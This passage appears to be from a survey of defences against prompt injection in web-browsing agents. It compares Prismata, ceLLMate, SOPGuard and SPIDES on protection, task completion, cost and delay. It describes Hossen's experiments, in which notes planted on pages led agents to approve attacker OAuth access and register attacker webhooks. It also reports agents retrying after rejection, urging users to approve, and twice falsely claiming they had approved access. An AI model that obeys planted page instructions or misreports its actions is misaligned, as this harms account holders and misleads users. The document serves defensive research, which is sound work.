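Prismata works on text, and its test agent received each page as text. An agent that uses screenshots could also take instructions from a picture, or from small changes to an image's pixels that a person wouldn't notice. Villa and Tan acknowledge that these attacks would still work against agents using Prismata. They think the same permissions could be mapped onto regions of a screenshot but leave that to later work.

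Some of Prismata's protection should still work against an attack through an image. The action gate doesn't look at pictures when it decides whether the password button suits Alice's task. If the agent acts by supplying element identifiers, the enforcement code should still reject a click on that button after a picture has fooled the agent. An agent that clicks at screen coordinates supplies no identifier to check, so a filter on outgoing requests would have to stop the attack. SPIDES avoids image attacks by giving its agent only a text version of the page, but its agent then can't do tasks that depend on what a picture shows.

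ceLLMate has a different gap, the WebSocket traffic that its filter doesn't cover. Meng and colleagues explain that a WebSocket message often contains a small, application-specific change in a private or binary format, so a general filter can't easily tell what the message does. They leave the problem to future work.

A defence that acts earlier, such as Prismata, could help by disabling a chat box's "Send" button before the browser produces any message. The site's server could also check the message, because its developers know the format. Blocking all WebSocket traffic would stop such messages too, but sites that rely on live updates would no longer work properly.

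### An agent that approves access for a stranger

Some actions grant new permissions, which makes a single mistake unusually harmful. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, studied two of them. The first is approving a request under OAuth, a standard that lets one application use a person's account with another service. The account holder approves by pressing a button on the service's consent screen. The second is registering a webhook, an address to which a service automatically reports events in the account.

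Hossen ran a small web server that gave each party its own host name, so the browser treated them as separate origins. In the consent scenario, the user asks the agent to read a page about exporting billing data and summarise the next steps. An attacker has added a two-sentence note to the page, worded like ordinary workflow text, with a link to a second origin. The link leads to a page showing a third-party application's request for access to the user's account.

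In the webhook scenario, the user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks listed in a guide. The attacker's note supplies a webhook address, and the form for registering it is on another origin. The user has asked for setup work but has not chosen where the account's billing events should go.

The agents used Browser Use, an open-source framework, with Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5. Without a defence, they completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs (53 approvals and 20 webhook registrations). When a harmless note replaced the attacker's, they sent no such request in any of 92 runs. In all 53 approvals, the consent screen displayed a code containing the word "privileged", and in ten of them the page also displayed an instruction to review the request first.

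Attacks in WASP rarely succeed from start to finish. Hossen's attacks succeed more often, probably because they take fewer steps. They need only one button press or one submitted form, so the agent has few chances to fail once it accepts the instruction.

The success rate of 100 percent applies only to these pages and notes. On an earlier version of the consent pages, GPT-5.4 approved access in four of ten runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in all ten. When Hossen used a less direct note in small print, the figures fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and four for Claude Haiku 4.5. Each scenario in the main test repeated one task with one note, so the 73 runs are better evidence of how consistently the agents behaved than of how many real pages could cause the same mistake.

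### An instruction to the model and a check at the service

Hossen tested two safeguards based on the rule that only the user's task can authorise access. One added the rule to the agent's prompt, and the other had the service enforce it. The table compares them in the consent scenario with Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Safeguard | Attacks that ended in approval | Authorised approvals completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
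| None | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Instruction to the model | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Check at the service | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

With ten runs, the true attack success rate under the instruction could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent, and chance alone could explain the difference between seven and ten approvals. The experiment still shows that the instruction did not reliably stop the attack.

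The instruction worked much better on the earlier pages, where only one attack in ten succeeded. Those pages marked the attacker's note as untrusted in their code and used the same vocabulary as the instruction. Hossen changed several features between the versions, so we can't tell from the comparison which one mattered. A developer who tested only on the earlier pages would still have trusted the instruction too much.

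The check at the service works as follows:

1. Before the agent opens a page, the service receives a list of what the task authorises. Hossen calls this list the authority envelope. It names an application and an account, or a webhook address, and it is empty for a task that only asks for a summary.
2. When a request arrives, the service compares its details with the list.
3. The service completes the request if the details match and rejects it otherwise.

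Across both scenarios, the agents tried to complete the attacker's action in all 70 runs with this check in place. They often tried again after a rejection, and the service rejected all 103 requests. It accepted the request in all 73 runs where the user's task named the action.

In another test, the user authorised access to one account, but the consent screen was for a different one. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs, and the service stopped it. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and sent no request in eight runs. If the list had named only the application, Claude's approvals would have gone through.

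The attack could continue even after the service had rejected it. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks with the check in place, the agent's final answer listed approving the request as a next step for the user. In two others, the agent incorrectly reported that it had approved access. Users who followed the advice would press the button themselves, and a check meant for agents might not apply. Hossen therefore recommends that the service report its decision directly to the user.

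The check's perfect score depends on a correct list. Hossen's task-reading program recognises only the two forms of authorised task used in the experiment and returns an empty list for anything else. A system for real users would have to interpret freely worded requests, and its mistakes would block actions the user wanted or allow ones they didn't. It would also need to notify the service that an agent was using the session and send the list through a channel that no web page could alter.

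Hossen's server didn't require another login or an administrator's approval, as some services do before granting sensitive access. Those steps might stop an agent that can't complete them alone. The check also took the scope of access (what the application may do with the account) from the service's record of the request instead of from the user's task. In practice the application chooses the scope it requests, so Hossen notes that the list would have to include the scope.

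### Why granting access is hard for task-based permissions

Most permissions in this field last only as long as the task, but an OAuth approval remains in force after the task ends. Once the attacker's application has access, it can contact the service from its own computers, and those requests do not pass through a filter on Alice's browser.

Checking only the general kind of action is also not enough. A policy that allows webhook registration would fit the user's request to finish the setup, but it would let the attacker choose the address. Hossen's check blocks the attacker's address by rejecting any address the user did not name. If the agent finds a legitimate address in a genuine guide, the check rejects that too, and the user has to repeat the task with the address written out.

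Where a check runs also affects what information it can use. A webhook registration contains the address, so a browser filter such as ceLLMate's could compare it with the task. The approval in Hossen's consent scenario sends only the scope code, while the service keeps the application and account in its own record. ceLLMate might be able to read those details from the consent page, as it reads the total from Amazon's checkout page, if the service's sitemap specified where to find them.

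Hossen did not test ceLLMate or Prismata. In the consent scenario, Prismata's gate should classify the "Approve access" button as unrelated to writing a summary. The webhook scenario would be harder, since a registration form plausibly belongs to a setup task. Confining the agent to the right form would not show whether the attacker had supplied the webhook address.

### Tasks, time and money with Prismata

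Villa and Tan's WebArena tests show how much Prismata hinders ordinary work. The table gives the share of tasks the agent completed, averaged over three runs.

| Condition | Without Prismata | With Prismata |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Shortcut pop-up | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| Completion pop-up | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Ignore pop-up | 0% | 19.9% |

Prismata lowered the agent's average task completion rate by 3.3 percentage points when there was no attack, a loss of about one in nine of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Under attack, Prismata raised the average rate from 4.5 to 23.0 percent because the pop-ups no longer diverted the agent from its tasks.

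Whether Prismata increases the total number of completed tasks depends on how often attacks occur. If a share *a* of tasks meets one of these pop-ups, the two versions complete the same number when

29.9(1 − *a*) + 4.5*a* = 26.6(1 − *a*) + 23.0*a*

*a* ≈ 0.15

Prismata would therefore complete more tasks overall only if more than about 15 percent of tasks encountered such an attack. Most users probably encounter attacks far less often, so the reason to use Prismata is to prevent theft and account changes, which this calculation doesn't include.

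Prismata also needs extra model calls to label each page. In matched runs of 20 tasks, the estimated total cost rose 47 percent, from $1.105 to $1.623. These figures include savings from caching, which lets Prismata reuse earlier labels and parts of earlier prompts. Caching saved $2.92 in the Prismata runs, which would have cost about $4.55 without it. A user who visits many unfamiliar sites would have fewer stored labels to reuse.

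The time spent on model requests increased more than the cost. Villa and Tan report these averages for the same matched runs:

| Part of the system | Without Prismata | With Prismata |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web agent | 1,650 seconds | 1,781 seconds |
| Policy model | None | 459 seconds |
| Action gate | None | 1,098 seconds |
| Labelling of content sources | None | 790 seconds |

The total time is about two and a half times the original, though a user might not wait that much longer because Prismata can send many labelling requests at once. The action gate takes the most time because it makes a separate decision for each button, link and form field.

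### Page delays with ceLLMate

ceLLMate needs no model while it filters requests, so it adds much less time at each step. Meng and colleagues measured this with a script that made 11 navigation actions on GitLab. The script took 13.93 seconds without ceLLMate. With a sitemap of 100 entries it took 14.94 seconds, or 7.25 percent longer, and with 300 entries it took 16.02 seconds, or 15 percent longer. That amounts to between a tenth and a fifth of a second per action. The extension also used about 25 megabytes of memory.

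The test ran without an agent. Meng and colleagues expect the delay to be negligible compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model, which seems reasonable. However, the measurement starts after ceLLMate has chosen the policies, so it omits the model calls used to choose them and the time the user spends reading and approving the policies.

The ceLLMate experiments also don't measure how many tasks an agent can finish under the policies. Meng and colleagues considered existing benchmarks unsuitable for measuring this across a wide range of sites. Their accuracy scores for choosing policies are only a rough guide to task completion, because a task can still fail under a correct policy if the list of outside domains omits one that the page needs.

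### SOPGuard's task scores and interruptions

SOPGuard calls a model to trace where text came from, but it does less extra work than Prismata. Wang and colleagues ran BrowserOS with and without SOPGuard on three general benchmarks: Mind2Web, a difficult set of tasks from WebArena-Infinity, and REAL, which simulates real websites. The table gives average scores over five runs, where 1 is perfect. The first number in each pair is the score without SOPGuard.

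| Model | Mind2Web | WebArena-Infinity Hard | REAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.175 / 0.175 | 0.160 / 0.164 | 0.156 / 0.156 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.278 / 0.272 | 0.400 / 0.412 | 0.534 / 0.528 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.328 / 0.324 | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.156 / 0.167 |

No score changed by more than 0.012, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Five runs are too few to rule out a small loss, but some scores rose and others fell. Both versions completed all 100 harmless tasks that Wang and colleagues built from SOPBench's pages.

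SOPGuard increased running time by 2.07 to 5.79 percent, or about one to five seconds per task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing also increases the cost of model use, but they don't say by how much. They suggest using open-source models to reduce that cost. A cheaper model might trace sources less accurately, as GPT-5.4-mini did in their tests, and so miss more leaks or raise more false alarms.

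These scores don't show how often SOPGuard would interrupt a user, because Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy of tracing and didn't count pop-ups. Zverev and colleagues recorded 0.22 approvals per completed task on MicroNet, or about one for every four or five tasks. The pop-ups are unlikely to be spread evenly, since 22 of MicroNet's 56 ordinary tasks require data to move between sites. Answering one pop-up at the pace of the participants in Yan's simulation could take longer than all of SOPGuard's processing for a task.

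### SPIDES and the number of approvals

SPIDES completed 67.1 to 86.1 percent of MicroNet's ordinary tasks, depending on the model. With all five models, it did better than UCM, the defence that hides content written by users.

Zverev and colleagues also compared the defences at the same level of protection. They extended SOPGuard and UCM to ask for approval before any action that might break SPIDES's rules. With a limit of eight approvals per task, SPIDES completed more tasks than either on every model. Hiding untrusted text lets the agent do more work before its context becomes untrusted, so it needs approval less often.

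On this comparison, SPIDES is the better choice for someone who wants protection against attacks within a site as well as between sites. Someone concerned only about leaks between sites might prefer the original SOPGuard, which requires far fewer approvals. A limit of eight approvals is also generous, given how readily people in Yan's study approved unrequested actions.

### What tests on weaker agents can show

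In Villa and Tan's main test, the undefended agent failed 70 percent of its tasks. A defence can lower the completion rate only by stopping tasks the agent would otherwise finish, so the 3.3-point loss mostly reflects Prismata's effect on the other 30 percent. The test provides little evidence about whether Prismata would have left the right controls available for the tasks the agent failed.

In a preliminary run of Villa and Tan's setup, the larger GPT-5.4 completed 33.6 percent of the tasks, compared with 30.8 percent for GPT-5.4-mini, so the agent's model was also not the main reason for the low completion rate there. Ordinary agents reached 55.1 percent on WebArena in the later tests of planning in advance. A better agent can therefore do many tasks that Prismata's test barely covers.

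Those additional tasks are probably longer and use more controls, which gives Prismata more opportunities to disable something necessary. Suppose it wrongly blocks each necessary step with the same probability, each decision is independent, and the agent can't find another way. Prismata preserved about 89 percent of the completed tasks in the test. For tasks four times as long, it would preserve

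0.89^4 ≈ 0.63

or 63 percent. The loss would grow from about one task in nine to more than one in three, although Prismata's error rate at each step had not changed.

A stronger agent could also do better than this calculation suggests. If Prismata disabled one link to a product, the agent might find the same product through the search box. It is impossible to tell from these results which effect would be larger. SOPGuard's results leave similar doubt because BrowserOS scored below 0.35 in seven of the nine combinations of model and general benchmark. The SPIDES tests are better evidence about capable agents because they used newer models that finished most of their tasks, but the sites were simulated and correctly labelled.

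Villa and Tan's evaluation software can check Prismata more directly by replaying the steps of a task that an undefended agent completed and recording whether Prismata would have blocked any of them. This removes the random variation between two runs of the agent. It may exaggerate the loss in completed tasks, because the agent might have found another route when blocked. Researchers could still apply it to long tasks completed by a much stronger agent to find which necessary controls Prismata removes.
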